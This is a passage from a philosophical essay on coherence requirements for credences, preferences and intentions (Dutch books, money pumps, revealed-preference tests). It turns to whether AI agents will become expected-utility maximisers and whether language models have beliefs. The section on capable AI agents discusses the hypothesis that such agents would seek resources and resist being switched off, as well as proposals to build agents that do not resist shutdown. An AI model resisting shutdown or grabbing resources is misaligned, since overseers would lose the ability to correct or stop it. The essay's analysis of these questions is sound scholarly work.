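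To solve the paradox, Makinson distinguished between the rationality of each belief and the rationality of the whole set. The example shows only that each belief is rational. Makinson accepted the unwelcome consequence that the beliefs of the book's author are not rational as a set and must change. It is hard to see what the author should change, because he has good evidence for every claim in the book, and giving up the preface would mean believing that he had made no mistakes. Makinson (2012) later accepted, in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and looked for criteria for when a person may keep them.

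Some arithmetic makes the later view attractive. Suppose the book contains 300 claims, and the author has a credence of 0.99 in each and treats them as independent. His credence that all of them are true should then be 0.99^300, or about 0.05, so he should be about 95 per cent sure that the book contains an error. These credences are coherent. The conflict appears only when we say that he simply believes whatever he is nearly sure of. Closure makes the conflict worse by requiring him to believe the conjunction of all 300 claims, which he should be about 95 per cent sure is false.

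Philosophers disagree about whether the author in the preface paradox is structurally irrational. John MacFarlane thinks that coherence and the evidence conflict in this case, while Worsnip thinks that the author's beliefs are not even incoherent in the relevant sense. If Worsnip is right, the requirement of consistency covers only smaller or more direct conflicts between beliefs. We should be equally cautious about calling a language model structurally irrational when it gives 300 answers and warns that some of them are probably wrong.

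### Credences and Dutch books

The requirements on credences are more exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives three axioms for a probability function Pr:

- Pr(A) ≥ 0 for every claim A.
- Pr(A) = 1 if A is a tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not rain".
- Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

Credences that obey these axioms are probabilistically coherent. Many familiar rules follow from the axioms. For example, exactly one of "it will rain" and "it will not rain" must be true, so a person's credences in them have to add up to 1.

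Stronger versions of the second axiom require certainty about every logical truth, or even every necessary truth. On the strongest version, a mathematician with a credence of 0.9 in a true but unproved conjecture is incoherent, although 0.9 may fit her evidence much better than 1 would. This is Frege's problem again, and it means that nobody with limited time could achieve perfect probabilistic coherence.

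The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti connected coherence with betting. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain should regard £0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, whether she is buying or selling. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable at a person's own prices but together guarantee her a loss.

Suppose Nora has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it will not. She is willing to pay £0.60 for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and £0.50 for a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends £1.10 and receives £1 whatever the weather. Each ticket has a stake of £1, so her £0.10 loss is £0.05 per pound staked.

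De Finetti proved that a person's credences avoid every Dutch book if and only if they agree with some probability function. This is a representation theorem, a proof that behaviour obeys certain axioms exactly when some probability or utility function rationalises it. Both directions matter, because if coherent people were also open to Dutch books, avoiding a sure loss would not be a reason to prefer coherence.

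In a paper on testing AI systems, the economist Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, uses the theorem to measure how incoherent a set of stated probabilities is. Let p₁, …, pₙ be Nora's credences in n claims. A bettor chooses a stake bᵢ on each claim, which is positive if he buys a ticket from her and negative if he sells her one. Let tᵢ be 1 if claim i is true and 0 if it is false. Then:

bettor's profit = b₁(t₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(tₙ − pₙ)

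L = the largest profit he can guarantee in every possible outcome, given that |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1

Finding L is a linear program, which means maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, and computers have efficient methods for doing this. In Nora's case the bettor should sell her half a ticket of each kind, so that both stakes are −0.5:

profit if it rains = −0.5(1 − 0.6) − 0.5(0 − 0.5) = 0.05

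profit if it does not rain = −0.5(0 − 0.6) − 0.5(1 − 0.5) = 0.05

Any other stakes would leave him with less than 0.05 in at least one outcome, so L = 0.05. For coherent credences, L = 0.

L also has a meaning that does not involve betting. By the duality theorem of linear programming, it is the smallest d such that Nora could become coherent by changing each credence by at most d. She could lower 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.5 to 0.45, and no smaller changes would be enough.

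The measure has the advantage of checking all the relations among the claims at once. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and Nora has a credence of 0.4 in each candidate's winning and 0.6 in each one's losing. Comparing each claim only with its negation would reveal nothing wrong. But her credences in the three possible winners add up to 1.2 instead of 1, and a bettor who sold her a third of a ticket on each would collect £0.40 and pay out £0.33 whoever wins, so L is about 0.067.

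The credences also have to belong to a single agent. To test a language model, Andrews would assign it one role, such as weather forecaster, for a whole batch of questions, since it is not clear that answers given in different roles should fit together.

### Learning from evidence

The axioms apply to credences held at one time. The usual rule for changing them is conditionalisation. When someone learns E and nothing more, her new credence in any claim A should equal her old credence in A given E:

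new Pr(A) = old Pr(A given E) = old Pr(A and E) / old Pr(E)

Suppose Nora is now coherent. Before opening the curtains, she has a credence of 0.4 that there are dark clouds and a credence of 0.3 that there are dark clouds and it will rain. Her credence in rain given dark clouds is therefore 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If she opens the curtains and sees dark clouds, her credence in rain should become 0.75.

The philosopher David Lewis devised a Dutch book that takes place over time, against people who plan to do something else. Suppose Nora plans to raise her credence in rain only to 0.6 if she sees dark clouds. Before she opens the curtains, a bookmaker sells her three bets at prices she considers fair:

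| Condition for winning | Price | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| Dark clouds and rain | £0.30 | £1.00 |
| No dark clouds | £0.45 | £0.75 |
| Dark clouds | £0.06 | £0.15 |

She has paid £0.81. If there are no dark clouds, she receives £0.75 and has lost £0.06. If there are dark clouds, she receives £0.15, and the bookmaker then buys a £1 bet on rain from her at her new price of £0.60. If it rains, she wins £1 on the first bet and owes him £1 on the new one, so the two payments cancel out. She has again received £0.75 and lost £0.06.

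This argument is weaker than the one for the axioms. As Bas van Fraassen pointed out, the bookmaker has to know beforehand how Nora will respond to the clouds. If she has no plan and simply ends up at 0.6, he could not have been sure of a profit. So the argument shows at most that she should not plan to depart from conditionalisation. Dmitri Gallow also found that when the things a person might learn overlap, some Dutch books over time work against people who do conditionalise. And some epistemologists deny that rationality constrains how beliefs at different times fit together.

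The rule also assumes that Nora becomes certain of what she learns. Richard Jeffrey generalised it to uncertain evidence by averaging over the possibilities. If Nora only glimpses the sky, she might become 80 per cent sure that there are dark clouds. Her credence in rain is 0.75 given dark clouds and, say, 0.1 given none, so her new credence in rain should be 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.62.

### Preferences and money pumps

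The best-known requirement on preferences is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. People can violate it by following a rule that looks sensible. Suppose Omar is choosing between holidays in Lisbon, Madrid and Naples, and prefers whichever of two cities is better in at least two of three respects.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Lisbon | Madrid | Naples |
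| Food | Naples | Lisbon | Madrid |
| Cost | Madrid | Naples | Lisbon |

He prefers Lisbon to Madrid because of the weather and the food, and Madrid to Naples because of the weather and the cost. But he prefers Naples to Lisbon because of the food and the cost, so his preferences form a cycle.

A money pump is a series of trades that exploits such a cycle. Omar starts with a ticket to Naples. A travel agent offers to exchange it for a ticket to Madrid for £5, and he accepts because he prefers Madrid. He then pays £5 to exchange Madrid for Lisbon, and another £5 to exchange Lisbon for Naples. He has the ticket he started with and is £15 poorer. The pump works only if he considers each trade separately, since someone who saw the whole series coming might refuse the first exchange. (Whether such losses explain what is wrong with incoherence, or are only a sign of it, is disputed.)

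In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern extended the theory to risky options. A lottery, in their sense, is an option that leads to various outcomes with known probabilities. They used four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
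- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some mixture of A and C that she likes exactly as much as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the lottery is the same in both cases.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that she prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. If a lottery gives outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities q₁, …, qₙ, then:

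expected utility = q₁u(x₁) + … + qₙu(xₙ)

The four axioms are not equally convincing as requirements of coherence. Someone who cannot rank a career in law against a career in music violates completeness, but her attitudes do not obviously conflict. Independence is the most disputed, largely because of an example by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people would choose £1 million for certain over a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million, a 10 per cent chance of £5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them would also choose a 10 per cent chance of £5 million over an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million removed from each option, so no utility function fits both choices. Defenders of expected utility think these people are making a mistake, while others think it is reasonable to care about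 certainty for its own sake.

### Testing choices made on a budget

A researcher who observes a limited number of choices cannot apply all of these axioms directly. Andrews notes that some of them, including continuity, have no content when there are only finitely many options. Economists have therefore looked for conditions that a finite list of purchases meets exactly when some utility function could explain those purchases.

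Suppose Dana buys apples and pears. In the first week apples cost £1 and pears £2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 pears. In the second week apples cost £2 and pears £1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears. Each week she spends £10, when she could have bought the other week's basket for £8.

A basket is "revealed preferred" to another if the shopper bought it when the other cost no more, or if a chain of such comparisons links them. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, holds that if basket X is revealed preferred to basket Y, then the shopper never bought Y when X was strictly cheaper. Dana's purchases violate it. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy the axiom if and only if there is a utility function for which each basket was the best one the shopper could afford. (Hal Varian named the axiom in 1982, according to *New developments in revealed preference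 theory* (2019).) Afriat also showed that whenever such a function exists, there is one that is continuous, rises with every good, and is concave, which roughly means that extra units add less and less utility.

Afriat's theorem also gives a way to find out whether a utility function exists. We look for a utility level uₜ for each purchase t, and a positive number λₜ for the value of an extra pound at that time, such that for every pair of purchases s and t:

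uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of basket s at prices t − cost of basket t at prices t)

For Dana, this means u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Each basket would have to be worse than the other, so the inequalities have no solution.

Because the axiom only sorts purchases into pass and fail, Afriat also introduced a graded measure, the critical cost efficiency index. We count a comparison only if the rejected basket cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent, and the index is the upper limit of the values of e at which no violation remains. Dana's rejected baskets each cost £8 when she spent £10, so the violation remains at e = 0.9 but is gone once e falls to 0.8. Her index is therefore 0.8, while someone who satisfies the axiom has an index of 1.

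Federico Echenique has questioned common interpretations of the index, so it may not mean that Dana wastes a fifth of her money. Another measure is how much money a trader could make from her. He could buy the apple-heavy basket for £8 at the first week's prices and sell it to her for £10 at the second week's. He could also buy the pear-heavy basket at the second week's prices and sell it to her at the first week's. In total, he would make £4 out of the £20 she spends.

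The index can also miss a violation. If Dana had bought 6 apples and 2 pears in the second week, she would have spent £14, and that basket would have cost exactly £10 in the first week. She would still violate the axiom, since her first basket would have cost only £8 in the second week. But lowering e slightly below 1 removes the comparison that depends on this exact tie, so her index would be 1. Andrews proves that a researcher can avoid such ties by drawing prices at random from a continuous range, if the shopper always spends her whole budget and responds only to her current prices and income.

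Passing may also mean very little. A shopper who always faces the same prices and spends all her money cannot violate the axiom whatever she buys, so a useful test must vary prices a good deal. Even a good test provides little evidence about her beliefs. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) examined three studies, each with more than 1,100 people, in which each person made 25 choices about how to divide money between two securities. On average, people put more into the more expensive security in 24 to 34 per cent of their choices, even though swapping the two amounts would have given them the same gamble for less money. The proportion was about the same among the roughly one in five people whose choices fitted some utility function perfectly.

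### Beliefs and intentions

Some requirements connect what a person believes with what she intends. Means-end coherence rules out intending an end, believing that some means is necessary for it, and not intending the means. The shopper who does not intend to get on her bike violates this requirement. What Broome calls the enkratic requirement is to intend to do whatever one believes one ought to do, all things considered. Philosophers call violations of it akrasia, or weakness of will. Similarly, someone who believes that the earth is flat, and also believes that her evidence does not support this, seems incoherent even if she is right about her evidence.

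Coherence requirements can be understood in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with Ava, an environmental activist who believes that she ought to extinguish all human life but does not intend to.

- Narrow scope: if Ava believes that she ought to do it, then rationality requires her to intend to do it.
- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if Ava believes that she ought to do it, she intends to do it.

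On the narrow reading, Ava can comply only by forming the intention, while on the wide reading she can also comply by giving up the belief. Since Ava has the belief, the narrow reading implies that rationality requires her to intend to extinguish all human life. The wide reading does not imply this, because it concerns only the combination of her attitudes.

Ava's case makes the wide reading look better, since it would surely not be irrational for her to give up her misguided belief. Defenders of the narrow reading, such as Mark Schroeder and Niko Kolodny, reply that the two ways of complying are not equally good. It seems rational to form an intention because one believes one ought to act, but dropping the belief merely because one does not intend to act looks more like making excuses. Broome and others answer that the fault lies in the reasoning, and that a separate rule against basing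 beliefs on missing intentions can cover it. Adding that rule seems a small complication if it avoids the narrow reading's conclusion about Ava.

The wide reading works best for attitudes that someone has at the same moment. Suppose the requirement linked what Ava believes on Monday with what she intends on Tuesday. By Tuesday she can no longer change what she believed on Monday, so she can comply only by forming the intention. But people need time to adjust their attitudes, and it seems harsh to call someone irrational during the second it takes her to notice a conflict.

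Some philosophers have tried to explain means-end coherence as a case of closure. If intending to shop involves believing that one will shop, then the shopper believes that she will shop, and that she will shop only if she gets on her bike. Closure then requires her to believe that she will get on her bike. But means-end coherence requires her to intend to get on it, and a person can believe she will do something without intending it, for example when she expects to do it by accident. So something about the shopper's mistake still seems specifically practical.

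### One set of beliefs behind every choice

A person can have probabilistically coherent credences and make purchases that satisfy GARP without her purchases reflecting those credences. *Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) presents a test for someone who divides a budget between tickets, each of which pays out if a particular event happens. The test determines whether one unchanging set of beliefs and one risk-averse utility function could explain all of her purchases. A risk-averse person never prefers a gamble to a certain payment equal to the gamble's average payout.

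Suppose Leo can buy tickets that pay £1 if it rains on a certain day and tickets that pay £1 if it does not.

| | Price of rain ticket | Price of dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small purchase | £0.60 | £0.40 | 20 | 10 | £16 |
| Large purchase | £0.40 | £0.60 | 50 | 100 | £80 |

These purchases satisfy GARP. The tickets in the large purchase would have cost £70 at the prices Leo faced when he made the small one. He had only £16 then, so he never rejected them in favour of the smaller set.

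But no single belief about rain fits both purchases. With £16 he could have bought 16 tickets of each kind and been sure of £16. Instead, he chose to receive £4 more if it rained and £6 less if it did not. A risk-averse person would do this only if his credence in rain was at least 0.6. With £80 he could have been sure of £80, but he chose to receive £20 more if it was dry and £30 less if it rained. This makes sense only if his credence in rain was at most 0.4.

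The general test extends this comparison to any number of events and purchases. It pairs larger payouts with smaller ones so that the person's unknown beliefs cancel out, then multiplies the corresponding price ratios. If the person is maximising expected utility, the product never exceeds 1. For Leo it is (0.60/0.40) × (0.60/0.40) = 2.25. Echenique and Saito prove that the test is exact, so whenever the purchases pass, some set of beliefs and some risk-averse utility function explain them all. Their test needs only a finite list of purchases, whereas Leonard Savage's 1954 method for deriving beliefs and utilities from a person's preferences assumed a ranking of every conceivable option.

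Someone can have a single set of beliefs and still fail to maximise expected utility. In an example adapted from Echenique and Saito, a red ticket pays £10 if a red ball is drawn from an urn, and a green ticket pays £10 if a green ball is. When red tickets cost £1 and green ones £2, Mei buys two of each. When both cost £1, she buys eight red tickets and no green ones. She then values an eighth red ticket at least as much as a first green one. If she were maximising expected utility, she would therefore have bought only red tickets on the first occasion, when they were half the price of green ones. Yet a risk-averse person who thinks the two colours equally likely could make both purchases if she valued gambles in some other way.

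Whether Mei is irrational therefore depends on whether coherence requires maximising expected utility. Some people also prefer known risks to unknown ones. They may consider several possible sets of probabilities and choose the option with the best worst case. With only two events and two purchases, the test cannot distinguish such a person from someone with a single set of beliefs, but with more purchases that person can fail it. Andrews suggests that such caution might be desirable in an AI system that faces real uncertainty, and mentions weaker tests that allow for it.

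He also proposes a graded version of Echenique and Saito's test, which developers could use in training. This version counts one payout as larger than another only if it is still larger when multiplied by a fraction e, and the score is the largest e at which the purchases pass. In each of Leo's purchases, one payout is twice the other, so his score is 0.5.

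## Why should anyone be coherent?

Leo's ticket purchases fit no single belief about rain, but that doesn't explain why he should mind. Some ways of becoming coherent even make things worse. Jo, the would-be killer, could become coherent by deciding to use the cleaver, and Ava could do so by intending to extinguish all human life, which she believes she ought to do.

Philosophers call it "bootstrapping" when an attitude, however bad, seems to create a reason for whatever fits it. Suppose Jo plans to kill someone and can do so only with a cleaver. If Jo had a reason to be coherent, Jo would then have a reason to use the cleaver. The wide-scope reading of the requirements was supposed to prevent this, because it also lets Jo comply by dropping the plan.

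Joseph Raz argued that if Jo has a reason to be coherent, Jo has some reason to decide on the cleaver, as well as a reason to drop the plan. A reason to reach a goal is normally also a reason to take any effective means to it. Someone with a reason to be in Paris, for example, has some reason to take the train and some reason to fly. Deciding on the cleaver is an effective means to coherence, so Jo has some reason to do it. Kieran Setiya's version relies on a weaker principle, that reasons carry over to necessary means. If Ava is psychologically unable to give up her belief, forming the terrible intention is her only way to become coherent, so a reason to be coherent would give her a reason to form it.

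According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome rejects even the weaker principle, while Michael Bratman holds that someone who cannot change the attitude at fault no longer has a reason to be coherent. Both replies are possible, but a simpler explanation is that Jo and Ava never had a reason to be coherent.

### Kolodny's challenge

Niko Kolodny argued for this diagnosis in his 2005 paper "Why Be Rational?". In "Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?", he calls the idea that there are requirements of "formal coherence as such" a myth. He asks what reason there could be to be coherent.

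Some philosophers argue that we have reason to be coherent because coherence serves some further good. For Christine Korsgaard, that good is being an agent at all, and for Michael Bratman, it is governing one's own life. They have to show that coherence always serves the further good, and that everyone always has a reason to want that good. The first claim is doubtful, since someone with two contradictory beliefs about medieval history can govern her life perfectly well. Nicholas Southwood instead treats the reason to be coherent as basic, much as H. A. Prichard thought that nobody could derive moral duties from anything more fundamental. But it is much less obvious that we should avoid incoherence for its own sake than that we should keep our promises.

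Kolodny also doubts that such a reason could have any place in someone's thinking. When Ali wonders whether he can fly, he should consider the evidence about people and flying. A belief's fit with his other beliefs is a sign that it is true only if he has good evidence for those other beliefs, and then that evidence settles the matter.

Kolodny still has to explain why incoherence looks like a fault. He suggests that Ava, who believes she ought to act, thinks she has a conclusive reason to act, and from her own point of view she is ignoring that reason. This explains Ava's case but not Nora's, because Nora's credences about rain conflict even if she has never thought about which credences she ought to have.

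### Three replies

Broome distinguishes what rationality requires from whether anyone has a reason to comply. A club can require its members to wear ties whether or not they have a reason to wear them. On this view, Kolodny's challenge threatens only the authority of the requirements, not their existence. According to a review of his book *The Normativity of Rationality*, Kiesewetter objects that it is unclear what a rational requirement would be if we might have no reason to comply with it. The objection has some force, because calling people irrational is a more serious criticism than saying they broke a club's rules.

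Kiesewetter argues that if someone's attitudes are incoherent, at least one of them must lack adequate support. This answers Kolodny's question, since nobody needs a further reason to do what they already have reason to do. It also deals with Jo, who has no reason to want Jay dead and so no reason to pick up the cleaver. Attitudes that are each permissible but clash with one another are still a problem for this account.

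Kolodny and Errol Lord have suggested a way around this problem for intentions. Getting on the bike was optional before the shopper decided to shop, but her decision changes her reasons and makes it required. This is a harmless case of bootstrapping. To exclude harmful cases like Jo's, they would have to say that only permissible intentions can change a person's reasons. It is harder to see how adopting one credence could give someone a new reason for another.

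As Daoust (2023) describes his view, Worsnip instead holds that we should treat incoherent combinations as off-limits when we deliberate. The shopper can consider riding to the shop or staying at home, but she excludes shopping without getting on the bike. She then chooses between the remaining options on their merits. On this view, coherence is never weighed against evidence, and Jo gets no reason to use the cleaver, because dropping the plan is one of Jo's options and everything favours it.

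One possible reason for her to leave the incoherent option off is Worsnip's proposal that incoherent attitudes are hard to sustain in full self-knowledge. If the shopper is fully aware that she must get on her bike and that she does not intend to, and feels no pressure to change anything, it is doubtful that she really intends to shop. Weakness of will is a problem for this proposal, since some smokers seem to know clearly that they ought to stop and still not intend to. Worsnip's account of deliberation is nevertheless the most attractive of the three replies, because it fits how people use coherence. We rarely believe something in order to be coherent, but we do notice when we cannot coherently hold two attitudes together.

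### Does the loss explain the fault?

A blunter answer to Kolodny, based on Dutch books and money pumps, is that incoherent people lose money. But Nora loses her £0.10 only if a bettor who knows both her credences offers her both tickets and she buys them. She could protect herself by never betting, but her credences would conflict just as much. David Lewis and David Christensen, among others, conclude that the loss only reveals a fault that was already there. Exploitation also doesn't cover every case, since there is no obvious way to make money from Ava's failure to intend what she believes she ought to do.

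The bets reveal that Nora values one thing in two ways, since a certain £1 is worth £1.10 to her when it comes as two tickets. (This assumes that a pair of tickets is worth the sum of their separate prices. She could deny that, but she would have to explain why owning the first ticket makes the second worth less.)

Another argument for coherent credences does not involve money. We can measure the error of a credence by squaring its distance from the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Nora's total error if it rains is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.41. The table compares her with a coherent version of herself and with Otto, who is coherent but almost certain that it will stay dry. The last column assumes that it rains on 60 per cent of days.

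| | Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Error if it rains | Error if it is dry | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Nora made coherent | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 | 0.485 |
| Otto | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The coherent Nora has a smaller error whatever the weather. De Finetti proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a smaller error however things turn out, and in 1998 the philosopher James Joyce built an argument for coherence on results like this. His argument is probably the best answer to Kolodny about credences, since anyone forming beliefs already wants them to be accurate. Kolodny could still reply that the reason to be coherent comes from accuracy and not from coherence itself. Otto's row supports this reply, because Nora would be foolish to become coherent by adopting Otto's credences.

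### Success in an environment

Gerd Gigerenzer and others who study ecological rationality would judge Nora and Otto by how well their forecasts perform in the environment they actually face. By that standard, Nora's incoherent forecasts are about twice as good as Otto's coherent ones, and repairing her incoherence would improve her score by only 0.005.

Omar's cyclical holiday preferences are another example. He counts the points in favour of each option, which is quick. Simple rules like this can predict about as well as elaborate ones when information is scarce. If Omar takes one holiday a year and chooses between two cities, the cycle may never leave him worse off. Hal Arkes, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig reviewed the research on violations of coherence in 2016 and found little evidence that these violations harm people.

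Applying the ecological standard takes more information than checking for coherence. The evaluator has to decide what counts as success and know the environment, which may change. If it started raining on one day in ten where Otto lives, he would become the better forecaster without changing his mind. Jo's aim violates neither standard, since Jo could be both coherent and successful.

### Will capable AI agents be coherent?

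Some AI safety researchers have used exploitation to predict how very capable agents will behave. They argue that an agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes throw away things it values, and that very capable agents will not do this, so they will act as expected-utility maximisers. This matters to them because they expect many such agents to seek resources and resist being switched off. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* presents the first claim as the lesson of "a large family of coherence theorems".

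Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replied that no theorem establishes that step. A strategy is "dominated" if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain credences, not preferences. The complete class theorem, a result in statistics, concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

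So completeness needs a separate argument, and Thornley thinks the money pump for it fails. Suppose Iris owns a Fabergé egg and has no preference between it and her lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg would not make her prefer it to the album, as it would if she were indifferent, so she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. A dealer offers to swap the egg for the album, and then to swap the album back for the egg if she pays a dollar. She has no preference against either swap, but if she accepts both, she ends up with the egg and a dollar less.

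Iris can avoid this by following a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, she will refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. This policy never requires her to act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own responses. It is not quite enough as Thornley states it. If the second offer were the egg plus a dollar, Iris could still miss out on the extra dollar by keeping the egg at the start. She would also have to look ahead and rule out any plan that is worse than another available plan, which she can do if she foresees the offers.

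Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book defends money-pump arguments, holds that the options a person has already turned down cannot affect what it is rational to choose now. Thornley answers that, whether or not this is true of rationality, the prediction about AI requires that capable agents will in fact ignore their past options. They have a good reason not to, since a policy of taking those options into account protects them from money pumps.

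Critics objected that the title is wrong because the theorems exist and plainly concern coherence, but this is mostly a dispute about wording. A better objection is that an agent that sticks to its past choices will gradually start to look as if its preferences were complete. Once Iris has swapped the egg for the album, she behaves like someone who ranks the album at least as high. But the ranking she seems to have depends on the order of the offers, so an observer could not have predicted it from a utility function she had all along. Critics also asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley has since proposed deliberately building agents with preferential gaps so that they do not resist being shut down.

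In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), the philosopher Adam Bales finds money-pump arguments more convincing than Thornley does, but he also rejects the prediction. He accepts that there are exploitation arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but finds none for continuity. Someone who violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some disaster, and also a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of it, which may be odd but doesn't guarantee a loss.

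Bales also doubts that capable agents will avoid every possible exploitation. Company boards vote by majority, which can produce cycles like Omar's, yet they survive in competitive markets. A would-be exploiter usually has easier methods, such as lying. Making an agent fully coherent also takes effort that its developers could spend on improving, say, its understanding of the stock market. And maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable if the agent distinguishes enough possible situations.

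Finally, he argues that we would learn very little from the prediction even if it were true. Omar's three exchanges maximise utility if he values a Madrid ticket most at noon, a Lisbon ticket most at one o'clock and a Naples ticket most at two. Any behaviour counts as maximising if the utility function is strange enough, so we would also need to know what sort of utility function the agent is likely to have.

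Bales ends with a weaker claim, that the risk of exploitation will probably push advanced AI some way towards maximising expected utility. Grace (2021) had defended a similarly modest claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, responding to Rohin Shah, who denied that such arguments show that AI will pursue goals. The arguments support little more than a push of unknown strength. Experiments are needed to measure how far existing models have moved in that direction.

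### When values conflict

People also value coherence as a guide to the truth. If a detective's witnesses contradict one another, at least one of them is wrong, and the account that fits everything else is usually the right one. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that language models could benefit in the same way, because truths are connected and falsehoods tend not to fit with them. A model could use coherence to fill gaps and correct errors in its training text.

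Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, argues that this works much less well for questions of value. He draws on value pluralism, the view associated with Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams that there are many distinct values, which can conflict and have no common measure. Suppose a friend asks what you think of his dull novel. Honesty favours telling him, but kindness favours sparing him. When two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one must be false, but honesty and kindness can conflict without your having made a mistake. Whichever you choose, you may reasonably regret what you gave up. Queloz concludes that a method that makes a model's moral claims consistent by filtering out conflicts may distort the values it is supposed to capture.

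Queloz describes such truths as inconsistent, which is too strong for this example. "Honesty favours telling him" and "kindness favours sparing him" can both be true, unlike the cook's three beliefs about eggs. There would be a contradiction only if, all things considered, you ought to tell him and it is also not the case that you ought to. Utilitarians, who measure everything by a single value, would deny that there is any lasting conflict.

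His point about filling gaps is more convincing. From "Paris is west of Prague" we can infer that Prague is east of Paris. But even if honesty mattered more than kindness in the case of the novel, we cannot infer that it matters more at a deathbed. If pluralism is right, coherence with earlier verdicts is weak evidence for a new one. Coherence still constrains plans, though, since nobody can carry out both an intention to tell the friend the truth tonight and an intention to spare him.

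## Do the norms of coherence apply to language models?

We can criticise people for incoherence because they have beliefs and intentions that can conflict. It is less obvious that a language model has any. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, divide the problem into three questions:

- Does a model have internal states, such as beliefs, that rational norms could govern?
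- If so, do norms of coherence govern them?
- If they do, does the model meet those norms?

A toaster has no beliefs that could contradict each other. Philosophers call such things arational, meaning that rational norms don't apply to them. Someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not is irrational, because the norms apply to her and she violates them. If language models are arational too, a contradiction in a model's output is a product defect, perhaps a serious one, but not a failure of rationality.

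The word "rational" is also ambiguous. In AI research it often means only that a system does what it is supposed to do, which Hofweber and colleagues call the deflationary sense. In their representational sense, whether a system is rational depends on the inner states that led to its behaviour. Suppose one program advises taking an umbrella because it represents rain as likely, while another gives the same advice every day. Both succeed when it rains, but only the first could be rational in the representational sense. The representational sense is the relevant one here because coherence is a relation between inner states.

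### Why a pure text predictor might have no beliefs

One argument that language models have beliefs is that they seem to know things, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and whoever knows something also believes it. Hofweber and colleagues think this argument is too quick. We can learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, even though the snow knows nothing about wildlife, and a model might carry information in the same way.

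In their own argument, they grant that a model's internal states represent the world and ask whether any of these representations are beliefs. They say that beliefs differ from other representations because their standard of correctness is truth. A man who has never cooked can imagine that he is head chef at a French restaurant without making a mistake. But if he believes it, his belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes him more confident in the kitchen.

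Pre-training adjusts a model only to predict existing text. Right after this stage, the model's internal states work as they should if they help it assign the right probabilities to the next token. An accurate picture of the world will often help with this, but if a simpler, false picture predicted the text better, the states that formed it would not be defective. Because the standard for these states is how well they fit the text, Hofweber and colleagues conclude that they are not beliefs.

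Hofweber and colleagues' argument is more careful than the common complaint that models only predict tokens. Millière and Buckner (2026), in their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call that complaint the redescription fallacy because it mistakes a system's training objective for a full description of what the system does. Hofweber and colleagues accept that a text predictor may do much more internally, but they infer the standard for each internal state from the goal of training, and that inference is doubtful.

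Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that a system may track the truth in order to achieve some other goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, not truth, yet people have beliefs. Similarly, natural selection favoured hearts because they helped animals reproduce, but a heart's job is to pump blood. A state inside a text predictor might likewise have the job of registering which country a city is in, because that is how it helps with prediction. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that a false state would be just as good if it predicted better. But an exaggerated belief in the danger of snakes may have helped our ancestors survive, and it was still false. Hofweber and colleagues need to explain why selection for reproduction can give human states a standard of truth when selection for prediction cannot do the same for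 a model's states.

Some philosophers also reject the premise that belief aims at truth. *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?* rejects it but holds that evidence of truth constrains belief. On that view, we should ask whether a model's states respond to evidence, which they might do even without further training.

### From reward to a standard of truth

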